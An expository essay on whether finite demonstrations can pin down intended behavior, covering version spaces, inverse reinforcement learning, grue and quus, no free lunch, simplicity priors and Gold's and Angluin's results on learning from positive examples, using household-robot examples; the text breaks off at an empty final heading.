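# Can Any Finite Set of Demonstrations Pin Down Intended Behavior?

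## Demonstrations, intended behavior and what pinning down means

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, teaches a machine a task by showing it examples of the task done well. Engineers use it when a task is easier to perform than to describe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. The teacher can supply only finitely many examples, and the machine must then act in situations they didn't cover. Whether the examples determine what it should do in those situations depends on which rules other than the intended one fit them equally well.

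Suppose a household robot watches a person choose between two mugs on the kitchen table, a red one on the left and a blue one on the right. The person takes the red one. This happens every day for thirty days, with the mugs always in the same places. All thirty examples fit "fetch the red mug" exactly as well as they fit "fetch the mug on the left", so the last twenty-nine don't help the robot tell which rule is intended. A single example with the red mug on the right would separate the two rules, because the person would then reach to the right.

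Real robots have much the same problem. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), a two-armed robot learned to grasp a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Its performance dropped drastically when its surroundings changed slightly, because it had learned to base its decisions on them as well as on the cube.

### The question, stated exactly

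A demonstration is a situation together with what the demonstrator did in it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) allows demonstrations to be either single state-action pairs or whole trajectories, each recorded in some context, such as a task description. The intended function, *f*, is the rule the demonstrator wants the learner to follow in every situation. A rival is a different rule that agrees with every demonstration so far.

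Which rivals exist depends on the hypothesis class *H*, the set of rules that the learner can adopt at all. With one red mug, one blue mug and two places to put them, there are two possible situations and two possible actions, which makes four rules:

| Rule | Red mug on the left | Red mug on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the red mug | take left | take right |
| Fetch the blue mug | take right | take left |
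| Fetch the mug on the left | take left | take left |
| Fetch the mug on the right | take right | take right |

The first morning's demonstration eliminates the second and fourth rows. The remaining rules form the version space, which Mitchell (1977) described in *Version Spaces*. He applied the idea in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy by discarding candidates that conflicted with each new instance. In the slides for his textbook *Machine Learning*, Mitchell (1997) defines a hypothesis *h* as consistent with a set of examples *D* if *h*(*x*) equals the correct answer for every example *x* in *D*. The version space is the subset of *H* that is consistent with *D*. The definition also applies to trajectories. *Programming-by-Demonstration for Long-Horizon Robot Tasks* (2023) counts a robot's policy as consistent with a demonstration if it produces the user's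 trace of actions from the same initial environment.

Let *X* be the set of situations that matter. A set of demonstrations *D* pins down *f*, relative to *H* and *X*, if every *h* in *H* that fits *D* agrees with *f* on all of *X*.

Under this definition, several rules may survive if they act alike on *X*. A teaching set must meet a stricter condition, that only one rule in *H* fits it. The definition also assumes that *H* contains *f*. If it does not, the demonstrations may eliminate every rule, and the condition then holds trivially because no rules are left to check. When *H* does contain *f*, extra correct demonstrations can only help, since they can only shrink the version space, while extra rules in *H* or situations in *X* can only make the behavior harder to pin down.

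In the kitchen example, whether a set of demonstrations is enough depends on *H*. A robot that can form only rules about color needs one demonstration, which rules out "fetch the blue mug", the only rival. For a robot that can form all four rules in the table, two demonstrations are enough, one for each position of the red mug. But a robot that can also take account of the time of day might adopt "fetch the red mug before noon and the left one after", which two morning demonstrations would not rule out.

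*The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, makes the same point about a program that predicts whether a user will read an article. The program uses yes-or-no features, such as whether the article concerns crime or music, which can combine in 16 ways. After seeing 5 of these combinations, it can make predictions about unseen ones only because *H* excludes so many rules. Sixteen combinations allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different rules. If *H* contained all of them, five examples would leave 2¹¹ = 2,048, and for any unseen combination exactly half of those would predict that the user reads the article. The no free lunch theorem generalizes this observation.

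A change in *X* can matter as much. If the red mug will always be on the left, one demonstration pins down everything that matters, even for the robot with all four rules. "Fetch the mug on the left" stays in the version space but does no harm. If *X* includes mornings with two red mugs, or with a red bowl and no mug, the demonstrations so far are not enough, and it may be unclear what *f* itself should be, since the person may never have thought about those cases.

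The learner's preference among the remaining rules also matters. Most learning programs return one rule rather than the whole version space, so they need some way to rank the rules in it. For such a learner, only the top-ranked rules have to agree with *f* on *X*. If two robots are trained on the same thirty mornings and the mugs then change places, a robot that ranks rules about color first will fetch the right mug, while one that ranks rules about position first will fetch the wrong one. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) describes how such a ranking arises without anyone choosing it. When a background texture always accompanies an object in the training data and is easier for the model to learn than the object's shape and pose, the policy can learn to depend on the texture, even where shape and pose predict the correct action better.

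Theorists often suppose that the learner prefers simpler rules, and call the resulting ranking a simplicity ordering. Their standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that outputs a given object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program prints it, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Changing the language shifts these lengths by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for long objects but can change the order of short ones. For example, the position rule is the simpler of the two in a language with a built-in command for "left" and none for "red", but the order reverses if the language has a command for "red" and none for "left".

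### States, actions and rewards

Fetching a mug is a long series of small movements, each of which changes what the robot can do next. The usual model for such a series is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor γ. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of the same reward now.

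A policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A reward function *R* scores states or actions, and the agent looks for a policy that maximizes the expected long-run total, *R*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …. In the kitchen, a state might record the positions of the gripper and both mugs, and the reward might be 1 when the red mug reaches the person's hand and 0 at every other step. The exact statement of the question still applies, with states as the situations and policies as the rules.

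### Behavior, reward, and reward without the mistakes

A teacher may want to pin down only the behavior. The robot should do what the teacher would want in every situation that matters, regardless of why it does so. Behavior cloning pursues this goal directly by fitting a policy to the demonstrated states and actions.

Or the teacher may want the robot to learn the reward behind the behavior. Inferring a reward function from observed behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that learns from an expert's routes how to drive across a city as fast as possible. Behavior cloning may teach it to turn right at a certain intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. IRL might find that the expert preferred roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, a preference the robot can apply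 to streets that aren't in the examples. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a similar reason for learning the reward, which comes from the economist Robert Lucas. People's decision rules change when their environment changes. To predict what they will do in a new environment, an observer needs to know the rewards they actually face, and a different reward that reproduces their present behavior may not be enough.

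The reward is much harder to pin down than the behavior. Suppose the person with the red mug really wants tea that stays hot, and the red mug is the only insulated one in the house. A reward for hot tea and a reward for red mugs then lead to the same policy in every state of this kitchen. They lead to different policies only in another kitchen, where the insulated mug is blue. Even a constant reward is compatible with any behavior because, as Cao and colleagues point out, it makes every action optimal.

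Infinitely many reward functions explain any optimal policy, so Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a weaker goal than revealing the teacher's exact reward. They seek demonstrations from which the learner infers a reward whose optimal policy does about as well as the teacher's own, measured by the teacher's reward. Although the learner infers a reward, they judge success by the behavior that reward produces.

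Both of these aims treat the person's actions as correct, but people make mistakes. One morning the red mug is on the right, and the person, half asleep, takes the blue one on the left. Taken literally, this demonstration rules out "fetch the red mug", the rule the person had in mind. A third aim is to infer the person's reward function while allowing for such mistakes. This requires some account of the planner, the procedure, rational or not, that turns a person's reward function into behavior. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that the usual view of goal inference offers no guidance on how to separate the good part of human decisions from the bad part. This gap matters most to anyone who wants a policy better than the demonstrator's.

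Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give an example in *Robots That Know What to Ask* in which nobody makes a mistake. A person shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table while concentrating on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions. The cup passes a nearby laptop at varying distances, so the robot cannot tell whether the laptop was unimportant or the person had too much else to attend to.

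This follows from their model, in which each feature *i* of the task, such as distance from the laptop, has a weight θᵢ in the person's reward and a level of attention βᵢ in the person's demonstrations. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ), where φᵢ is the total amount of feature *i* along the trajectory. Weight and attention enter only as a product, so a laptop that matters a great deal to a distracted demonstrator can produce the same distribution of trajectories as one that matters slightly to an attentive demonstrator. When attention is near zero, every value of the weight fits the data about equally well.

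### Three obstacles

When a robot fetches the wrong mug, another demonstration would often have prevented the error. There were too few examples, or too few of the right kind, to rule out another interpretation, and somebody could have supplied the missing one by moving a mug. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) gives a mechanical example in which one recorded path of a robot's hand may fit both a sliding joint and a hinged one. A short pull on a handle looks much the same on a drawer as on a wide door, but a longer pull would distinguish them.

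More demonstrations can't distinguish between goals that always produce the same behavior. In this kitchen, a reward for hot tea and a reward for red mugs favor the same actions, so no number of demonstrations there would show which one the person has in mind. Researchers call a reward identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind determine it uniquely, apart from specified harmless changes. The person's reward is not identifiable in this kitchen. That doesn't matter if the robot only has to choose the right mug there, but someone who plans to move it to another house needs demonstrations from a different environment or another kind of information. *Masked IRL* (2025), for instance, combines demonstrations with instructions in ordinary language because many reward functions can explain the same demonstration.

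The remaining problem is that some situations that matter cannot be demonstrated. The rivals prescribe different actions in them, but nobody can show the learner what to do. Merker and colleagues mention obstacles at the edges of a robot's workspace, which the demonstrator may be unable to include in a demonstration.

Some gaps in a set of demonstrations can be filled with more examples. *Physical AI* notes that training covers the states in the demonstrations and misses the unseen states that a policy's own errors lead to, for example after a slightly misaligned grasp. A person who never fumbles a mug never shows how to recover from a fumble, but they could fumble one on purpose. Other situations can't be demonstrated, such as a fire in the kitchen or a request that comes up only once the robot can do things that nobody in the house can do. Suppose the teacher demonstrated every situation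 that anyone can demonstrate. If *H* contains rules that differ from *f* only in the remaining situations, those rules would all still be in the version space. What the robot did in a fire would then depend on how it ranked those rules, and no further demonstration could change the outcome.

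## Why no finite set is enough without assumptions

Nobody can demonstrate what the robot should do in a kitchen fire, but ordinary situations that happen to be missing from the demonstrations pose much the same problem. The argument that no finite set of examples is enough on its own has four premises:

1. There are finitely many demonstrations, and each shows what *f* prescribes in one situation.
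2. At least one situation that matters is missing from them.
3. For every rule in *H* and every missing situation, *H* contains another rule that differs from it only in that situation.
4. The learner has no grounds for preferring one rule that fits the demonstrations to another.

Changing *f*'s answer in a situation missing from the demonstrations produces a rival rule that still fits all of them, so the demonstrations don't pin down *f*. The learner has no grounds for preferring either rule and can only guess. The premise about *H* makes the rivals easy to count, but it is stronger than necessary, because a single rival that fits the demonstrations and goes wrong somewhere important would be enough.

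Suppose the robot decides whether to clear a mug from the table using four yes/no features: whether the mug is empty, whether it is cold, whether anyone is sitting at the table, and whether it is before noon. These features give 2⁴ = 16 possible situations and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible yes/no rules. Each demonstration in a new situation halves the number of rules that fit all the demonstrations so far. Ten distinct demonstrations leave 2⁶ = 64 rules, fifteen leave two, and it takes all sixteen to leave one.

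For each of the six situations still missing after ten demonstrations, every one of the 64 rules has a partner that differs from it only in that situation, so the robot would clear the mug under 32 rules and leave it under the other 32. This is true even if the mug in the missing situation is empty and the person cleared the mug in all seven other situations with an empty one.

With *n* situations and *k* possible actions, demonstrations in *m* distinct situations leave *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ rules that fit them. If there are infinitely many situations, any finite set of demonstrations leaves infinitely many rules, since changing *f* in any one situation that wasn't demonstrated gives another rule that fits. Limiting *H* to rules a computer can carry out doesn't help, because a program for *f* with one exception added is still a program.

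The argument doesn't apply to a teacher who can demonstrate the intended behavior in every situation that matters, but then the learner needs only a lookup table. To teach with fewer examples, the teacher has to limit *H* or give the learner a reason to rank some rules above others. Philosophers have proposed several such reasons, mostly in response to two puzzles.

### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman set out the older puzzle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). For some future time *t*, an object is "grue" if it is green and examined before *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. An object doesn't have to change color to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the same observations, but they disagree about emeralds first examined after *t*.

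Goodman introduced a second word, "bleen", to answer the objection that "grue" should be dismissed because its definition mentions a time. Things are bleen if they are blue and someone examines them before *t*, or if they are green and nobody does. For a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" has to mention a time. An object is green if someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so the form of the definitions can't show which is the better one to use.

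Goodman's solution was entrenchment. People have made many predictions with "green" and almost none with "grue", and he held that this record entitles them to keep using "green". This seems right as a description of human practice, but the record comes from the history of a language and can't be found in any collection of emeralds. A robot without that history would have to get it from its designers or some other source. Entrenchment also favors old terms over new ones that may be better, although Goodman let a new term inherit some standing from related terms already in use.

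### Plus and quus

In Saul Kripke's puzzle, from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's concession that he had given himself only finitely many examples of the function he meant.

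Kripke's puzzle resembles grue with numbers, but it raises a different question. In Goodman's puzzle, the meanings of "green" and "grue" are settled, and the problem is which to project onto unexamined emeralds. Kripke's skeptic asks what makes it true that Jones meant plus. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the skeptic grants Jones a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about her mind and behavior, and argues that none of these facts rules out quus. Applied to teaching, Goodman's puzzle is about how a learner should continue from the examples, assuming that the teacher intended some function. Kripke's raises the possibility that there is no fact about which function the teacher intended, in which case the demonstrations have nothing to pin down.

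Kripke found that conclusion intolerable, and most replies try to find the missing fact. Jones might point to a general instruction she learned as a child, such as to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The skeptic can reply that by "count" she meant something that agrees with counting only for small heaps. A teacher who adds spoken instructions to the demonstrations faces the same objection.

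Jones's dispositions are a more promising candidate. Perhaps she means addition because she would give the sum for any addition problem, including those nobody has set her. But some numbers are too large for any human brain to add, and the skeptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if her dispositions determine what she means, 28 is correct. Kripke also objects that what Jones means bears on what she *should* answer, whereas a disposition is only a fact about what she would answer.

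Simon Blackburn responds to the point about large numbers by comparing Jones to a glass on Earth, which is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay before it got there. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without its nature changing, while Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add such large numbers. Jared Warren tries to deal with mistakes by counting only what people do in normal conditions, when they are clearheaded and nothing interferes with their thinking. But a clearheaded Jones who answers 125 could be adding correctly or quadding incorrectly, and it is hard to see how a description of normal conditions could rule out the second without assuming that she means addition.

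These objections also apply to a person teaching a robot. Even if we knew what she would do in every situation, we might not know what she intends in situations she can't handle or where she tends to make mistakes.

### Natural properties and shared biases

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis looks for the answer in the functions themselves. Some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that have them really are alike. Green things resemble one another more than grue things do, and cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of quadding are not. Quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Jones therefore intends to add by default. She could intend to quadd, but she would have to say or think something that counted against addition.

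Lewis argues that an interpreter needs some default of this kind. The interpreter describes a person by two functions, *C*, which gives a probability to each way the world might be, and *V*, which gives each of these possible worlds a desirability. The pair fits the person if, after any evidence she might receive, she would do something that the pair ranks at least as high as the alternatives. Worlds in which her evidence and behavior are the same form a group, and fit depends only on each group's total probability and its average desirability, weighted by probability. An interpreter can therefore swap the values of both *C* and *V* between worlds in the same group and fit the person exactly as well as before. On such an interpretation, a woman who makes tea every morning might be hoping that everything out of her sight is horrible, and no amount of behavior could refute this. A later no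 free lunch result about planners and rewards supports a similar conclusion.

Lewis adds a principle of "humanity" to exclude such readings. An interpreter should attribute to a person the attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived that person's life, including a bias toward believing that things are green rather than grue.

Something like this seems to work well in everyday teaching. Two people who watch the same demonstration usually generalize it in the same way because they share many biases, which neither has to spell out. But this success depends on the learner having those biases, and it isn't evidence that a machine has them. Lewis thought the preference for natural properties was part of what it is for a thought to have content at all, rather than a fact about human psychology. Even if he is right, a robot still needs a way to tell which rules are natural.

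Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Kripke and Crispin Wright, is that Jones knows that 125 accords with what she meant without inferring it from the naturalness or simplicity of a hypothesis about her past usage. This is a serious problem for a theory of self-knowledge, but it matters much less for a robot, which has to infer somebody else's rule.

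### The no free lunch theorem

In machine learning, the counting argument takes the form of a theorem about average performance. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) judges an algorithm by its error off the training set, meaning in situations its examples don't include. If each answer is scored only as right or wrong, then, loosely speaking, each of any two algorithms has the lower expected error on as many target functions as the other. This holds even if one algorithm uses cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the learning method that does best on held-back examples, and the other chooses the method that does worst. Some other measures of error, such as squared error, allow distinctions between algorithms.

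Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a version that is easier to state. Let *X* be a finite set of situations and *Y* a finite set of answers, and suppose that every function from *X* to *Y* is equally likely to be the target. Then, for any training set, any algorithm is expected to get (|*Y*| − 1)/|*Y*| of the remaining situations wrong. That is half with two possible answers and nine tenths with ten. The proof uses the same argument as the count of the mug rules, stated in terms of probability. However many examples the algorithm has seen, each answer in an unseen situation still has probability 1/|*Y*| of being correct.

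Lattimore and Hutter reply that it is unreasonable to treat all functions as equally likely. If they were, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. The assumption also puts nearly all the probability on rules without any pattern. With 1,000 situations and two possible answers to each, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one rule in a thousand has a description that short. Hardly any of the rest could be what a person intends, since nobody memorizes a table of a thousand unrelated answers.

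This seems to be a decisive objection to the claim that all learning methods are equally good in practice. It doesn't settle what should replace the uniform distribution, and under some non-uniform distributions all algorithms still tie. Lattimore and Hutter favor the Solomonoff prior, which weights a function by the programs that produce it and halves a program's contribution for each extra bit of length. In a result they call "extremely weak", they prove that some algorithm then does better than chance, provided that the training data cover all but a fixed number of a large enough set of situations.

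One of their examples shows that the result still depends heavily on the choice of data. The situations are the sixteen strings of four bits, from 0000 to 1111, and the correct answer is the first bit. Suppose a learner that adopts the simplest rule consistent with its data sees only the first eight strings, for which the answer is always 0. It will probably conclude that the answer is 0 for every string, and so be wrong about the other eight. If a coin toss instead decides whether the learner sees each string, it will very likely find the intended rule.

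### Simple in which language?

A change of language can shift Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of an interpreter that lets programs in one language run in another. That length depends on the pair of languages and can be arbitrarily large. We can easily make a particular rival simple by changing an ordinary programming language so that the single bit 1 outputs the rival, while a 0 followed by any ordinary program runs that program. The new language can express everything the old one could, using one extra bit per program, and the rival's description is now one bit long.

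If the learner starts with such a ranking, demonstrations that fit both rules can't correct it. Write *P*(*f*) and *P*(*h*) for the probabilities that the learner gives to the intended function and a rival *h* at the start. Both rules predict every demonstration in *D* with certainty, so by Bayes's rule

*P*(*f* | *D*) / *P*(*h* | *D*) = *P*(*f*) / *P*(*h*).

Even ten thousand demonstrations on which *f* and *h* agree leave the ratio unchanged. A single demonstration on which they disagree eliminates *h*, however simple *h* is, so a finite set can be enough when only finitely many rules rank above *f*.

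Choosing a language still requires an assumption, even if nobody would use one with a one-bit command for some bizarre rule. Lattimore and Hutter accept that the choice matters a good deal for small examples like theirs, but they expect the quirks to disappear with more than 1,000 situations for "natural" reference machines. They are probably right about any language an engineer would choose. But their argument relies on the word "natural", as Lewis's does, and the theory of complexity doesn't define it. *A Mathematical Theory of Generalization*, an early paper of Wolpert's, notes that there was no known way to single out a most reasonable measure of information independently of a model. Even Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), who argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that Solomonoff's method essentially solves the problem of induction, treat the prior as a starting assumption,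 comparing it to the non-logical axioms of a deductive system.

### Where the assumptions come from

Mitchell defines bias as anything, apart from consistency with the examples, that leads a learner to choose one generalization over another. Gordon and desJardins, who quote his definition, distinguish representational bias, which restricts *H* to the rules a learner can express, from procedural bias, which ranks the rules in *H* by the order in which the learner considers them. The counting argument shows that a learner needs at least one of these biases to generalize from a finite set of demonstrations to a situation outside it.

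A learner might acquire its bias from earlier tasks, but it would then need some way of generalizing from those tasks to the next one. A finite number of tasks leaves many ways of doing so, just as ten demonstrations left 64 rules about mugs. Wolpert, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, concludes that anyone who fits a rule to examples is implicitly assuming something about the physical universe. When the examples come from a teacher, the assumption is also about the teacher, and the number of demonstrations she needs depends on how well that assumption matches the rule she has in mind.

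## Learning from examples of right behavior alone

A teacher who demonstrates only acceptable behavior leaves the learner to decide whether the actions she didn't take were also acceptable. Suppose a household owns good china and ordinary plates. Ordinary plates are acceptable at any dinner party, but good china is acceptable only at some. A robot sees someone lay out the good china for parties of two, four and six guests, and never sees an example of a wrong choice.

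### One right action or one of several

The robot can treat each demonstration as showing the only right action in its situation. On this exclusive reading, a demonstration eliminates every rule that prescribes a different action in that situation. If the person uses ordinary plates for a party of eight, the robot concludes that good china would have been wrong for eight.

The robot can also treat a demonstration as one of several permitted actions. On this permissive reading, a rule is a set of permitted pairs of situation and action, and a demonstration shows that one pair belongs to the set without ruling out any other action. The robot then learns nothing about the good china from seeing ordinary plates used at the party of eight, since ordinary plates are acceptable at every party.

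Neither reading is right for every task. A person who takes the left one of two identical mugs probably doesn't mind which she uses. If she takes the right one the next day, the exclusive reading leaves no rule that fits both days. The permissive reading handles this case, but it makes broad rules very hard to eliminate. "Up to six guests", "any even number of guests" and "any number of guests" all permit the three parties the robot has seen. If the person has "up to six guests" in mind, she will never do anything that conflicts with "any number of guests", because the broader rule permits everything the narrower one does. Examples of acceptable behavior can only show that a rule is too narrow, as a party of seven would for "up to six guests". So if *H* contains a rule broader than *f*, no set of correct demonstrations can pin down *f*.

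### Gold's theorem

A learner might still arrive at the intended rule by preferring it to the broader ones. E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) examines when this works. Gold was partly interested in how children learn to speak, and he treated a language as a set of strings. Whether children learn from correct sentences alone is now disputed, as *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) notes, but the mathematics applies to any set, including the set of party sizes for which good china is acceptable.

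In Gold's model, a teacher presents the members of an unknown set *L* one at a time. She may use any order and repeat members, but every member must appear at some point. After each example, the learner guesses a set. It identifies *L* in the limit if, whatever order the teacher uses, its guesses eventually settle on *L* and never change. A class of sets is identifiable if a single learner can do this for every set in the class. Although the presentation may go on forever, the learner has seen only finitely many examples when it settles.

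Gold proved that no learner can identify a class that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. One such class contains all the finite sets of party sizes and the infinite set "any number of guests". Suppose that some learner identifies every finite set in this class.

1. Show the learner a party of one, over and over. If this went on forever, it would be a proper presentation of the set {1}, so at some point the learner must guess {1}.
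2. Then show it a party of two, over and over. Everything so far fits {1, 2}, so at some point the learner must guess {1, 2}.
3. Go on to parties of three, four and so on, moving to the next size each time the learner guesses the set of sizes it has seen.

The whole sequence includes every party size, so it is a proper presentation of "any number of guests". But the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on that set. Any learner that succeeds on every finite set therefore fails on the infinite one.

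The proof assumes nothing about how the learner makes its guesses, so a better memory or a preference for simple rules would not help. A learner with such a preference might settle on "any number of guests" after seeing parties of every size up to a thousand. If the person meant "up to a thousand guests", no later example would correct it. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) finds that several well-known authors misread the theorem as a claim that complex languages are hard to learn. The learner fails because of the way the sets in the class contain one another. A single language, however complex, is easy to identify because the learner can always guess it. An infinite class is also easy if no two of its languages share a sentence, since one example then identifies the language.

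The difficulty disappears if the learner also sees mistakes labeled as such. *Inductive Inference of Recursive Concepts* (Mukouchi, 1994) gives Gold's proof that such a learner can identify any class whose members a computer can list and check. The learner goes through the list in order and guesses the first set that fits all the examples so far. Any wrong set listed before *L* either lacks a member of *L* or contains something outside it, so a labeled example eventually rules it out. Without labeled mistakes, the same learner gets stuck once it reaches a set broader than *L*.

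Other kinds of extra information can also help. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes work by Peng and colleagues in which the learner sees both strings of the language and traces of a machine's computation as it accepts them. The traces make languages identifiable across the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of formal languages by complexity. Examples alone are not enough even for the regular languages, the lowest level of the hierarchy.

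### Tell-tale sets

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a class is identifiable from positive examples exactly when each set *L* in the class has a finite subset *T*, its tell-tale, such that no set in the class contains *T* and is a proper subset of *L*. Once the learner has seen all of *T*, it can safely guess *L*. If the guess is wrong, the intended set can't be a proper subset of *L*, so it has a member outside *L* that will eventually appear among the examples.

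Suppose the possible rules are "*n* or more guests", one for each number *n*. The tell-tale for each rule is a party of exactly *n* guests, because any other rule that permits this party has a lower threshold and so is broader. The learner can guess that the threshold is the size of the smallest party it has seen, and it will be right once it sees a party of exactly *n*.

The condition fails if the possible rules are instead "up to *n* guests" for each *n*, together with "any number of guests". Any finite set of parties proposed as a tell-tale for "any number" has a largest member *m*, and "up to *m* guests" contains the whole set while being a proper part of "any number". Without the "any number" rule, a learner could identify the right rule by guessing that the limit is the largest party so far. A learner that may name two rules at a time can succeed even with "any number" included, by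 always naming it alongside that guess. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) generalizes Angluin's condition to learners that may make *k* guesses at once, of which at least one must be right.

A learner that is a computer program also needs a procedure for listing the members of each tell-tale, although the procedure need not indicate when the list is complete. In their survey *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) describe how sensitive the results are to small changes in the class. Angluin considered languages whose strings follow a template in which some parts can repeat. The class is identifiable if each of these parts must appear at least once, but not if they can be left out and the alphabet has at least two letters.

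Lange and Zeugmann found a class of sets that a program can identify only if it sometimes guesses too broadly and later narrows its guess, even though no example has contradicted it. For such a class, the program can't avoid permitting too much by always guessing the narrowest set that fits the examples. A robot that acted on its current guess would then sometimes do things that the person doesn't permit before it learned the exact rule.

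### Knowing that the guess is right

A learner can settle on the right rule without ever being able to tell that it has. Suppose the only candidate rules are to use the good china for any even number of guests, or for any number of guests. The learner can guess "even" until it sees good china at a party with an odd number of guests, and then switch. This strategy identifies either rule in the limit. If the person means "even", the learner is right from the start, but after ten thousand parties with even numbers of guests, it still can't rule out seeing good china at a party with an odd number next. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, use essentially this pair of rules, with strings in place of parties, to show that no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct guess.

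Ten thousand even parties could be overwhelming evidence for "even", but only if we know how the examples arise. Suppose half of the household's parties had an odd number of guests, and the person used the good china whenever she could. Under "any number", the chance that twenty parties in a row with the china would all be even is about one in a million. But if she mostly invites couples, the record would look much the same under either rule. Gold's model includes no assumption about which permitted examples come first, so a learner in that model can't treat a missing example as evidence.

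The stricter goal is finite identification, in which the learner makes only one guess and must be right. Mukouchi, and independently Lange and Zeugmann, showed that each set then needs a *definite* tell-tale, a finite subset that no other set in the class contains. A program must also be able to compute it. For example, if each set consists of the multiples of one prime number, the prime itself is a definite tell-tale, because it is not a multiple of any other prime. On the permissive reading, a definite tell-tale is a teaching set without labeled mistakes, which *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (Beros, Gao and Zilles, 2016) calls a positive teaching set.

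De Jongh and Vargas Sandoval show in *Finite identification with positive and with complete data* that a finite class is finitely identifiable from positive examples exactly when no set in it is a proper subset of another. If the examples also include labeled mistakes, every finite class is finitely identifiable. The exclusive reading, in which every rule gives exactly one action in each situation, is much more informative because no rule can permit everything that another does and something more. A finite set of correct demonstrations can therefore single out any rule in a finite *H*, provided the teacher can demonstrate the correct action in every situation.

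When there are infinitely many possible rules, a finite set of demonstrations may not identify the right one, even if no rule is broader than another. Suppose good china is acceptable for every number of guests except one, which the family considers unlucky. Each possible unlucky number gives a different rule, and none of these rules is broader than another. A learner can identify the right rule in the limit by guessing that the unlucky number is the smallest one it hasn't yet seen. But no finite set of parties shows which number is unlucky, because infinitely many numbers remain unseen.

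### Valid examples without the rule

Kleinberg and Mullainathan study an easier task than identifying the intended set *K*. Their learner produces one item at each step, and it succeeds if, after some point, every item is a member of *K* that the teacher hasn't yet presented. They prove that a single algorithm can do this for every countable class of infinite sets, including classes that no learner can identify.

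One of their examples uses sequences of equally spaced whole numbers. Some of the sequences have a starting point and others extend forever in both directions. A learner can't identify every sequence in this class, because the teacher can keep extending the examples downward, much as she kept adding guests in Gold's proof. But a learner that has seen 4 and 10 can safely produce 16, because the spacing must divide 6 and every sequence in the class goes on upward forever.

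In that example, the learner can find a number that belongs to every set still in the version space. Sometimes there isn't one, and the general proof needs another method:

1. Write the candidates as a list, *L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃ and so on. At step *t*, take the first *t* candidates and discard those that don't contain all the examples so far.
2. Of the remaining sets, keep each one that lies inside every remaining set before it on the list. The sets kept are nested, each inside the previous one.
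3. Produce a new member of the last set kept.

The intended set *K* is somewhere on the list. The learner discards any earlier candidate that lacks a member of *K* when the teacher presents that member. Only finitely many candidates come before *K*, so eventually all those that remain contain *K*, and from then on the learner keeps *K*. The last set kept is then either *K* or a subset of it, so everything the learner produces is valid, even though it never identifies which set is *K*.

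The learner gives up breadth, since the last set it keeps may be a small part of *K* and may go on shrinking as the examples accumulate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of the outputs it should. A learner can avoid the problem completely only if it can identify *K*, because a range of possible outputs that eventually matched *K* exactly would itself be a correct and final guess. With labeled mistakes, a learner can identify *K* and then draw on all of it, for any class that a computer can list and check. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) treats the trade-off as a matter of degree, setting separate minimum levels for precision and recall, and also covers teachers whose examples never include some parts of *K*.

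### Acting acceptably

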